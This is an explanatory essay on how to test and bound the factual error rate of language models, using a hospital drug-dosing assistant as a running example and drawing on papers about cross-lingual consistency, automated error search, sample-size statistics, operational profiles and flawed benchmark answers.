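Some staff may prefer to ask questions in their first language. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata, a volunteer-maintained public database, and made four false versions of each by changing the subject or object. They asked five models, in eight languages, whether each statement was true. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, accepted 85.4% of the true statements in German and 88.4% in Korean. Of the false statements with a plausible but wrong object, it rejected 58.0% in German but only 29.8% in Korean. A tester who used only true statements would have concluded that the model was slightly better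 in Korean.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost no such gap, rejecting 87.2% in German and 89.2% in Korean. It may have had an advantage because it also wrote the test sentences.

*PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on multiple-choice questions about the same facts in twelve languages. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged 54.2% in nine languages with plenty of training text and 42.3% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. It answered only 5.3% of the facts correctly in all twelve languages. If its results in each language had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.03%, so success in one language predicts success in another, but weakly.

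*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that when four open models repeatedly answered open-ended factual questions in several languages, the mix of answers also changed with the language. Better models may not remove this problem. According to *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), inconsistency between languages has moved to new tasks as models have improved, and it is more common for rarer information. A hospital would therefore have good reason to check for it in answers about the doses of seldom-used drugs.

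### Testing facts instead of questions

A developer might object that the hospital should count facts rather than possible questions. People can word questions in endless ways, but the facts behind them are finite, and databases already list many of them.

The objection is partly right for the hospital. If we ignore second drugs and differences in phrasing, the formulary contains 2,000 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 120,000 doses, and a tester could ask about all of them within a week at five seconds each. Asking whether each pair of drugs interacts would add 1,999,000 questions and take just under four more months. Running many queries at once would shorten both times, and a hospital that can automate the marking should probably ask at least the 120,000.

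A list of general-knowledge facts is much longer. Park and colleagues counted 112 million items and 788 million facts in a September 2024 copy of Wikidata. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.).

Asking about a fact once tests only one of the many prompts that could ask for it. A tester who gets a correct answer to "What is the adult dose of this drug?" still doesn't know whether the model will answer correctly when the same question is asked in shorthand, in Korean or after a misleading remark. Testing one question per fact has the same weakness as testing one input per equivalence class, because the tester has to assume that the result for one input holds for the others.

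Questions can also combine facts. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found in *The Earth is Flat?* that GPT-4 correctly answered 83.5% of yes-or-no questions that depended on one fact, but 65.7% of those that depended on two. For example, answering whether Michelle Obama's spouse studied at Harvard requires knowing who her spouse is and where he studied. Dose questions often have this form, as when a nurse describes a patient's illness and asks for the dose of the usual drug.

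Databases also have gaps. Only 2.1 million of the Wikidata facts, about 0.3%, had labels in all eight languages that Park and colleagues used. No database lists everything a nurse might need to know about a particular patient.

### Searching a knowledge graph

Since nobody can ask a model every possible question, researchers have written programs that look for questions it gets wrong. Wang and colleagues built one called FactChecker. The user picks a topic, such as emperors, and the program retrieves triples about it from Wikidata. It joins them into a knowledge graph, a network that links people, places and things by their relations.

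FactChecker then uses fixed rules to turn the triples into questions. From (Napoleon, native language, Corsican), it can generate a question about whether Corsican is Napoleon's native language. To generate a question whose answer is no, such as whether London is the capital of the USA, it replaces the object with one from another triple that has the same relation. It finds wrong options for multiple-choice questions the same way. It generates an open question, such as "What is the native language of Napoleon?", only when the graph contains a single answer. The expected answers come from the graph, so nobody has to write them.

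Wang and colleagues asked six models 22,500 questions on 15 topics. GPT-4 did best, with 78.2% correct, and Llama 2 13B did worst, with 55.4%. Human annotators checked 100 of the errors reported by the marking program and confirmed 93. On medical topics, GPT-4 answered 92.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly but only 55.7% of open ones, partly because the program sometimes rejected correct open answers.

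HalluHunter, a later version of the program, uses a model's earlier answers to choose the next questions. Wang and colleagues gave it graphs of more than 500,000 triples in each of three domains: the humanities, the social sciences, and science and mathematics. It starts each domain with 1,000 random questions of each type. It then calculates the model's accuracy on each relation, such as "prime factor" or "binding energy", and focuses the next 1,000 questions on the weakest 40% of relations while still trying others. The researchers ran five rounds on nine models for about $400 in fees.

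GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 65.8% on yes-or-no questions and from 82.9% to 54.1% on multiple-choice questions as HalluHunter's search focused on its weaknesses. It correctly answered 26% of questions about the binding energy of atomic nuclei (74 of 287) but 78% of those about genetic associations. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 31% of questions about prime factors (260 of 831), while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 correctly answered about 60%. HalluHunter told the models to answer every question and counted any abstention as an error, so the errors it reports may include some replies that a hospital would consider safe.

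### Following errors to similar text

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, search ordinary text instead of a graph. Their method, stochastic error ascent, explores 28.8 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia on a fixed budget. It works as follows:

1. The program picks 40 paragraphs from 13 subject categories, and GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions about each, including rewordings.
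2. The model under test answers them. Any paragraph on which it gets more than half the questions wrong becomes a "source error".
3. The program looks for paragraphs whose meaning is similar to that of the source errors, comparing article summaries first to save time. It picks 40 at random from the closest matches.
4. It repeats the questioning on the new paragraphs and drops any source error that has led mostly to paragraphs the model handles well.

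Twenty steps use 20,000 questions. Writing and answering them cost between $29 for GPT-4o mini and $77 for DeepSeek-R1, whose long reasoning made its answers expensive.

On questions chosen by Song and colleagues' method, the eight models tested had an average error rate of 38%, compared with 30% on the same number of questions from AutoBencher, an earlier method of generating hard questions. Each error cost 0.6 cents to find, versus 5.4 cents with AutoBencher. When the researchers chose paragraphs at random instead of by similarity, the cumulative error rate barely rose over the twenty steps, which is good evidence that errors tend to occur near other errors. Many of GPT-4o's errors concerned culture and the arts, while Qwen2.5 72B had a group of errors in health and the natural sciences.

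Sorokin and colleagues apply a similar idea to the way people make requests. Their program starts with random combinations of request features, keeps those that produce the worst replies, and swaps or alters their features to create new requests. A bad reply to a request for an Italian restaurant might lead it to try an Italian bar. On the in-car assistants, it found failures at about 2.5 times the rate of either random testing or a set of tests designed to cover combinations of four features. That figure includes wordy or unhelpful replies as well as factual errors.

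### What a search leaves unknown

One confirmed wrong dose proves that the assistant can make such errors. If testing finds several for the same drug, the hospital knows where to add a warning or block the assistant from answering. Searching the hospital's own formulary could therefore be well worth a few hundred dollars.

The hospital can't learn from the search how many errors remain. Twenty steps of stochastic error ascent cover 800 of 28.8 million paragraphs, or one in 36,000. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the starting paragraphs affect the result and that cost limits the scope of the search. Because the program searches near known errors, the weaknesses it finds partly depend on where it has looked, and its results reveal little about subjects it never reached. If it finds no errors, the model may have few, or the program may have started from the wrong paragraphs.

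The hospital also can't use the error rate from a search to estimate the error rate in daily use, because the program picks questions that the model is likely to get wrong. In one set of HalluHunter results, average accuracy fell from 60.5% in the random round to 37.3% in the fifth, although the models had not changed. Wang and colleagues suggest stopping when accuracy levels off or the search reaches little new material. Accuracy still fell by five percentage points in the fifth round, so there were more weak spots to find.

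A larger budget would have limited benefit. Song and colleagues paid about a fifth of a cent per question to test GPT-4o. At that price, asking 25 questions about every paragraph in their collection would cost roughly $1.5 million. A large AI company could afford that, but the resulting list of errors, though long, would cover only multiple-choice questions in English, each with a few wordings and no conversation before it.

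### Why coverage has no agreed denominator

Testers would like to report coverage, the share of the space that their tests have reached. In ordinary software, a tool can measure the share of a program's lines of code that ran during the tests, and everyone can agree on the total number of lines. This measure is meaningless for a language model, which uses much the same code for every question, so a single question would score close to 100%.

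Hudson and colleagues examined five popular open-source testing tools in March 2024. None helped testers judge whether a set of tests was adequate or avoid redundant tests.

Researchers have tried other totals, but each depends on someone's choices. Testers who count combinations of features, for example, must first decide which features matter. Adding a fourteenth feature with five values to the list for the in-car assistant would cut the coverage of any existing set of tests to a fifth, even though the tests and the assistant stayed the same.

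Sorokin and colleagues also measured coverage. They pooled the failures that all their methods found, grouped similar ones, and counted how many groups each method reached. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, their search reached 96% of the groups in one version of the assistant, compared with 88% for combination testing and 87% for random testing. This is a fair way to compare methods, but the total excludes failures that no method found.

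The coverage score for HalluHunter rose from 0.31 after the random round to 0.47 after the fifth. The score must measure something broader than the share of facts the program asked about, because in six rounds of 1,000 questions, each about one fact, the program can ask about only around 1% of a graph with 500,000 triples.

The hospital could likewise make its testing look thorough or negligible, depending on which total it used. A million different questions would cover 0.04% of the 2.4 billion cases, but would be enough to ask about each of the 120,000 doses eight times. Both totals give every case equal weight, whether staff ask about it fifty times a day or once in ten years. To check its limit on dangerous doses, the hospital has to sample at random from the questions staff actually ask.

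## How many tests a low error rate requires

A random sample can bound an error rate without testing every possible input. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is about as accurate in a country of 300 million as in one of 3 million, because its accuracy depends on how many people the pollster asks. So the hospital can learn how often its assistant's answers are dangerous by asking enough questions picked at random from those its staff send, without asking all 2.4 billion dose questions.

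### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the failure probability, the chance that one query from actual use ends in a failure. The chance that a query does not fail is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent queries all succeed is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose the assistant is ten times worse than the hospital's limit, so that p is one in 10,000. It would still get through 1,000 questions without a failure 90% of the time. To rule out such an assistant, the hospital needs a test so long that a bad assistant would rarely survive it. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means choosing n so that (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05:

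n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Solving for p instead of n gives the "rule of three": if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

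For a limit of one in 100,000, the exact formula gives 299,572 answers without a dangerous dose. That is about one in 8,000 of the possible questions and a month of the hospital's traffic. The assistant could produce the answers in 17 days at five seconds each, or faster if it handled several at once. But a pharmacist who needs two minutes to check each answer would take about 10,000 hours, or six years of full-time work. Raising the confidence to 99% changes the 3 in the formula to 4.6 and adds more than 5,000 hours of checking.

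"95% confidence" means that an assistant with an error rate above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of completing this many tests without an error. It does not mean that the tested assistant has a 95% chance of being safe.

An acceptable assistant can also fail the test. One that exactly meets the limit has a 95% chance of making at least one dangerous error in 300,000 answers. An assistant with half the permitted error rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would still fail about one time in four. The hospital could decide in advance to allow one dangerous error, but it would then need about 474,000 answers for the same confidence.

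### Clean results from short tests

Most published tests are far shorter than this. Kaur calls it "false certification" when a model with an unacceptable failure rate shows no failures in a test. Kaur writes about harmful outputs, such as instructions for crimes, but the arithmetic is the same for wrong doses. A model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 will show no failures on a suite of 313 prompts 73.1% of the time. That failure rate is 100 times the hospital's limit, so an assistant that gave ten dangerous doses a day would probably pass.

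Kaur's figures for longer tests give the chance of a completely clean result:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

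The largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur does not dismiss such suites. For a failure that occurs once in 100 answers, 299 prompts are enough to keep the risk of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are at least that long. A clean result on 520 prompts also shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.57%, though that would still allow 57 dangerous doses a day at the hospital.

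Short tests are even worse at detecting improvement. Suppose a buyer thinks it equally likely that a model fails once in 1,000 answers or once in 2,000. The worse model would answer 520 questions without an error 59% of the time, and the better one 77% of the time. An error-free test should therefore lower the buyer's probability that the model is the worse one only from 50% to about 44%.

These figures assume independent tests. If testers write ten versions of each question, a model that gets one version wrong is more likely to get the others wrong, so each extra version provides less information than a new question. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same question. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 300,000 answers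 are worth about 158,000 independent ones.

Testers also have to state what they are counting. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response from its Claude 2 model. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which matters more to users.

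### Aircraft software and rare faults

Aviation met the same arithmetic decades ago, with much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 analysis from NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for even one failure:

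| Copies running at once | Expected length of test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These systems were so expensive that testers could rarely run more than ten copies.

Testing takes less time for a system that gets inputs rarely, if testers can supply them faster than they would arrive in use. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that normally gets ten inputs a second would still need 1.14 million years of testing, but one that gets an input every hour would need 32 years, and one that gets an input every month would need 16 days. Butler and Finelli warned that these figures were optimistic. Systems that get inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Checking an answer from the hospital's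 assistant takes 24 times as long as producing it.

Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could shorten the process by fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

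Testing and fixing a program improves its reliability more and more slowly, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so developers fix them early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one improves the program less. In one command and control system, total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. By the 130th failure, the estimated mean was longer, and total testing time was 70 times that new mean.

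Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. A thousand such faults would together cause a failure about every five years, and finding and fixing one would reduce that rate by only 0.1%. A language model may have a similar problem if it has learned wrong doses for many drugs that staff rarely ask about.

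Their best-known result is that if a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The chance that it will last as long again is therefore one half. By this reasoning, a hospital that had seen 300,000 clean answers and knew nothing else about the assistant should expect even odds of a dangerous dose in the next 300,000, about a month of use. An observer with good evidence from elsewhere could be more confident, but mainly because of that evidence.

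Most uses of language models need far less reliability than this. Littlewood and Strigini cite a target for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The hospital's limit allows one dangerous dose every 240 hours, about four million times the aircraft rate. Butler and Finelli would class that as "low reliability", their term for more than one failure per 1,000 hours.

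According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The hospital's limit per answer is one-tenth of that rate. The difference arises because a reactor's emergency system rarely has to act, whereas the assistant answers a question about every nine seconds.

Littlewood and Strigini point out in a short retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the claim, the confidence required and how much testing someone can pay for. By then, faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt was about the testing equipment and the test oracle. Similarly, the hospital can easily afford to generate 300,000 answers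 but may not be able to afford to have them marked.

### The operational profile

The rule of three applies only if the test questions are a random sample from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system will meet in actual use. The same assistant can be acceptable in one hospital and dangerous in another. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer to one in a million questions about adults and one in 10,000 questions about children. In a hospital where 10% of the questions concern children, the overall rate is

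0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.0000109

or about 1.1 in 100,000, just over the limit. In a hospital where 80% of them do, the rate is about 8 in 100,000.

Benchmark makers choose questions that are hard enough to distinguish between models and clear enough to mark. These questions are therefore not a sample from any hospital's operational profile, which depends on what its nurses need to know. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues regard benchmarks as useful for ranking models but unsuitable for estimating reliability when the questions differ from those of real users.

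An error-free benchmark result puts no upper limit on a model's failure rate in use unless we assume some link between the benchmark's questions and users' questions. Kaur proves this with an extreme case in which the model fails only on questions that the benchmark almost never includes and users almost always ask. For example, an assistant that gave every child an adult dose could get a perfect score on a benchmark about adults.

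Kaur also compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real conversations with chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. Some of that gap is intentional, because the benchmark prompts are written to imitate attackers and most chatbot users are not attackers. The comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

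Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues build the operational profile into their method, HIP-LLM (short for "hierarchical imprecise probability"). They define reliability as the probability that a model will complete the next n tasks without a failure when users draw those tasks from a stated profile. The method divides the tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. The overall chance of success on one task is

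p_L = Σ_i W_i Σ_j Ω_ij θ_ij

where θ_ij is the chance of success in subdomain j of domain i, Ω_ij is that subdomain's share of the use within its domain, and W_i is the domain's share of all use. The reliability over n tasks is p_L^n, which is the same as (1 − p)^n. An assistant that exactly met the hospital's limit would have a 90% chance of getting through one day without a dangerous answer and a 5% chance of getting through a month.

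Nobody knows the values of θ_ij, so HIP-LLM estimates them from test results and prior beliefs. An assessor can give a range of prior beliefs instead of just one, and HIP-LLM calculates the highest and lowest estimates consistent with that range. For a subdomain with few test results, it also uses information from other subdomains in the same domain. In the hospital example, results for common antibiotics might affect the estimate for a rare one. That would reduce the number of tests needed, but it would be a mistake if the model had learned the wrong dose for the rare drug for an unrelated reason.

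The published experiments test the method on benchmarks rather than real use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied it to four OpenAI and Anthropic models on two coding and two reading benchmarks, and weighted each benchmark by its number of questions. They state that these weights are a stand-in and unsuitable for a real deployment. The models' success rates ranged from 42% to 91%, so the experiments provide little evidence about how the method performs near one failure in 100,000.

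HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts with no memory of earlier tasks. If a nurse's question depends on a patient's kidney failure mentioned three messages earlier, testers can count the whole conversation as one task, which would satisfy the assumption. The assumption fails for an assistant that remembers previous conversations or works through long chains of dependent steps.

A hospital can find its own operational profile by sampling from a record of the questions staff send. No record exists before the launch, so the hospital would have to start with a pilot in which pharmacists check every answer before anyone acts on it. The profile can also change after the launch. Staff may ask harder questions as they come to trust the assistant, and a new ward or a winter outbreak would change the mix of drugs they ask about. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that no one could test a program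 in one environment and use the results to predict its reliability in another.

### Real use as a test

A provider could argue that its model has already passed a much larger test than any hospital could run. Deployed models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). At one billion a day, they produce 300,000 answers every 26 seconds.

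Safety engineers call an argument from past failure-free operation a "proven in use" argument. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a typical case, in which a client wants approval for an operating system because its logs show about 100 million hours without a failure of a particular safety function. That is more than the statistical tables require, but Ladkin and Littlewood reject the claim because the tables are valid only under strict conditions. Every failure must have been detected, the failure probability must be constant, runs must not affect each other, and future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones.

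They insist that "the same" means identical, and give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. A certain combination of inputs switches the mode on and stops the software from doing its normal job. The manufacturer's records of ordinary use don't contain that combination. If a new customer's inputs match those records except that they occasionally include the combination, the customer will see failures that the manufacturer had no reason to expect from the records.

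The requirement to detect every failure is the hardest to meet for language models. Nobody checks the billions of answers they give, and users who ask for a dose usually don't know the right one. Suppose hospital staff notice and report one dangerous dose in twenty. A month with no reports among 300,000 answers then supports an upper limit on the error rate of 3 / (0.05 × 300,000), or one in 5,000. This is twenty times weaker than the limit the rule of three gives when every error is reported. In practice the hospital wouldn't know what share of errors staff report, so it couldn't calculate any limit.

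Updating a model can also invalidate earlier tests. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that a reliability claim holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware, and that testing must start again after any change unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. Fixing a fault also counts as a change. A hospital that needs a month to collect 300,000 answers might be unable to count any of them towards the new version when its provider updates the model. A large provider could collect that many again in seconds, but it would still have to mark them.

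Daniels and Tudor also object to the statistical model itself. They point out that a program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and fail the next day. Running a million copies for an hour each would not reveal the fault either. Ladkin and Littlewood accept that software fails systematically, but argue that the randomness comes from which input arrives next. Their argument holds for the hospital if testers sample questions at random and the mix of questions stays the same. If the mix changes with the seasons, a sample taken in summer would miss errors that only winter's questions trigger.

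Daniels and Tudor favour rigorous development and mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements over statistics. They cite aircraft software developed under the DO-178B standard. By 2021, after nearly 30 years, investigators had not attributed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service to such software failing to implement its requirements correctly. Some accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, happened because the requirements themselves were unsafe. A language model has no full specification, so its developer has far fewer requirements to prove that it meets.

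Real queries are still the best source of test questions. If the hospital picks answers at random from its records and pharmacists mark them, it gets a sample from the operational profile. Confidence in the result then depends on how many answers are marked, and the size of the record matters little.

### Testing where failures cluster

Estimating a low error rate takes even more tests than setting an upper limit on it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) aim to estimate failure rates as low as one in 100,000, or 99.999% accuracy. They calculate that an ordinary random sample would need 10 million answers to estimate that rate with a standard error of one in a million. Testers can sometimes reduce the number of answers needed by learning more from each one.

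Kim and colleagues tested three fairly small models on school mathematics problems, changing the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each problem. They found that failures clustered on a few values. One problem concerns a juggler, some of whose balls are golf balls, and some of whose golf balls are blue. In that problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another problem, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when one number was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

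Their procedure, the cross-entropy method, takes advantage of this pattern:

1. The program starts by choosing every value with equal probability and testing the model on a batch of problems.
2. It finds the values that were common among the failures and makes them more likely in the next batch. It does this for ten rounds.
3. It mixes the result with the original distribution, so that every version of the problem can still occur.
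4. It estimates the failure rate and corrects for having chosen difficult problems so often.

The correction counts a failure on problem Z as P(Z)/Q(Z) instead of 1, where P(Z) is the problem's probability under the original distribution and Q(Z) is its probability under the new one. If the program chooses a problem ten times as often as the original distribution would, a failure on it counts as one tenth. With this correction, the method can estimate the ordinary error rate, unlike the searches for errors described earlier.

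The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. Savings on the other templates ranged from almost nothing to about 17-fold. The 156-fold figure also depends on majority voting, in which the model answers each problem 16 times and its most common answer is used. Voting removes occasional slips and leaves the errors the model makes consistently, which are more clustered. A hospital assistant that answers once would make both kinds of error. With voting over four answers instead of 16, the saving on the same template was only 6%.

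Above all, the method relies on knowing the right answers. A program that fills in a mathematics template can also calculate the solution, so nobody has to mark the answers by hand. The hospital could automate marking in the same way for questions that need only a formulary entry and a child's weight. But the method would save little money on those questions, because 300,000 answers would cost about $600 at the fifth of a cent per question that Song and colleagues paid to test GPT-4o. The pharmacists spend most of their 10,000 hours on questions with no template, such as those about a patient with several illnesses, and Kim and colleagues did not test the method on anything similar.

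The program also needs examples of failures to identify where they cluster. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures. Their original distribution gave every value equal probability. The hospital would have to replace it with its own operational profile to get an error rate that applied to its staff.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to predict harmful behaviour that has not yet happened, such as a model giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Because a model's answers to the same query vary, they estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test that produces a safe answer does not show whether the query's elicitation probability is zero or one in 1,000.

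The riskiest queries in a large set are usually riskier than the riskiest in a small one, and Jones and colleagues found that the increase often follows a regular pattern. They convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be.

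As a hypothetical example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least one in 10,000. The values of −log p are then 13.8 and 9.2, so narrowing the group tenfold divides −log p by 1.5. Two more divisions by 1.5 give 6.1 and 4.1, so the forecast probability is about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

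When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time. For the hospital, a factor of ten could be the difference between one dangerous dose every ten days and one every day.

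The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it requires the operational profile, as the rule of three does. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. For most of their experiments they used the model's internal token probabilities, which a hospital with only black-box access may not have. Without them, the hospital must ask each question many times. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries.

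Repeated sampling could still save pharmacists' time, because they would write the correct answer to each question only once. At two minutes each, 1,000 questions would take 33 hours. A program would then have to compare every sampled answer with the pharmacist's. Jones and colleagues could detect harmful instructions by looking for a keyword, such as "bleach" in an answer about making chlorine gas, but no keyword identifies a wrong dose.

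Near misses also poorly predict systematic errors, which a model repeats whenever a certain kind of input occurs. If the assistant has learned the wrong dose of one rarely used drug, it may give that dose almost every time, yet reliably answer questions about other drugs correctly. The hospital could not detect this error from a line fitted to 1,000 questions that never mention the drug.

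## Telling a wrong answer from a right one

To count errors, someone must be able to recognize them. At the hospital, a pharmacist does this, taking two minutes per answer. Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the lack of a reliable way to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and they have worked on it for almost fifty years.

### The oracle problem

Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. A few years later, Elaine Weyuker described "non-testable" programs, which people write "in order to determine the answer in the first place". An engineer who writes a program to calculate the stresses in a new bridge, for example, has no list of correct values to compare with its output. Nurses likewise ask the hospital's assistant for a dose because they don't know it.

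Barr and colleagues define how good an oracle is by comparing it with an imaginary one that is always right, which they call the ground truth. An oracle is sound if every output it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct output. Real oracles generally can't be both. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the mistake a miss when the tester passes a wrong output, and a false alarm when the tester fails a correct one.

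Some failures can be detected without knowing the right answer. A crash or freeze is a fault in any program, and a monitoring tool can record it. A false sentence can't be detected this way, because a language model produces "give 3,000 mg" by the same process as "give 300 mg", and the server's log shows a successful reply in both cases.

Formal mathematics is at the other extreme, because a computer can check every step of a proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib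 communities, reports that several independent checks confirmed the proof and that the community certified it the next day. People only had to check that the formal statement at the end was the Riemann hypothesis, without trusting Claude or reading every line. No program can check a drug dose this way, because the right dose depends on how patients respond to the drug and does not follow from axioms.

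### Errors in the reference answers

The simplest substitute for such a checker is a list of questions with reference answers, as in a benchmark. A program can mark thousands of answers in minutes, but the people who wrote the reference answers got some of them wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects, is a well-documented case of a benchmark with wrong answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes an audit in which FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, found that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it checked. The benchmark's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. According to an update in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology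 answers*, the benchmark's co-developer Scale AI then ran its own checks and found an error rate of 18%, or 25% with another way of counting disagreement among experts.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole benchmark with outside experts assisted by several models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 1,143 had wrong reference answers, since some corrections changed only the explanation, which testers don't use for scoring. But correcting the questions and answers raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, its score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, so many of its recorded errors were due to mistakes in the benchmark. The checkers looked especially closely at questions on which models disagreed with the reference answer, so they may have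 overlooked some wrong reference answers that the models matched.

Hard benchmarks are prone to wrong reference answers because their makers often keep the questions that models fail. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and strong models fail 30% of the other 980 questions. Suppose the models also answer the 20 faulty questions correctly and are marked wrong. Keeping only the failed questions leaves 294 sound ones and 20 faulty ones, which raises the share of wrong references from 2% to 6.4%. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three leading models had all answered incorrectly, but they also compared sources and dropped 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because the questions were ambiguous or the sources disagreed.

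Careful checking can reduce errors in a benchmark's reference answers. For *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, a second person checked every question and answer. An audit of 481 reference answers then found faults in eight (1.7%), mostly because of ambiguous wording. By contrast, *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the items in two popular sets of sentences translated into formal logic.

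Even a 1.7% error rate in the reference answers is far too high for the hospital's purpose. It would make 1,700 of 100,000 reference answers faulty, while the hospital allows one dangerous dose in 100,000 answers. A perfect assistant would appear to fail 1,700 times. Pharmacists could check each mismatch and correct the reference, but they would have no reason to check cases where the reference and the assistant gave the same wrong dose.

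### Knowledge bases and experts

A knowledge base, such as an encyclopedia or the hospital's formulary, can supply reference answers on demand. Cheng and colleagues, for example, confirmed that the answers to their 2,104 recall questions appear in Wikipedia. This works only for facts the source contains. If the assistant names a side effect that the formulary doesn't mention, the assistant may be wrong or the formulary may be incomplete.

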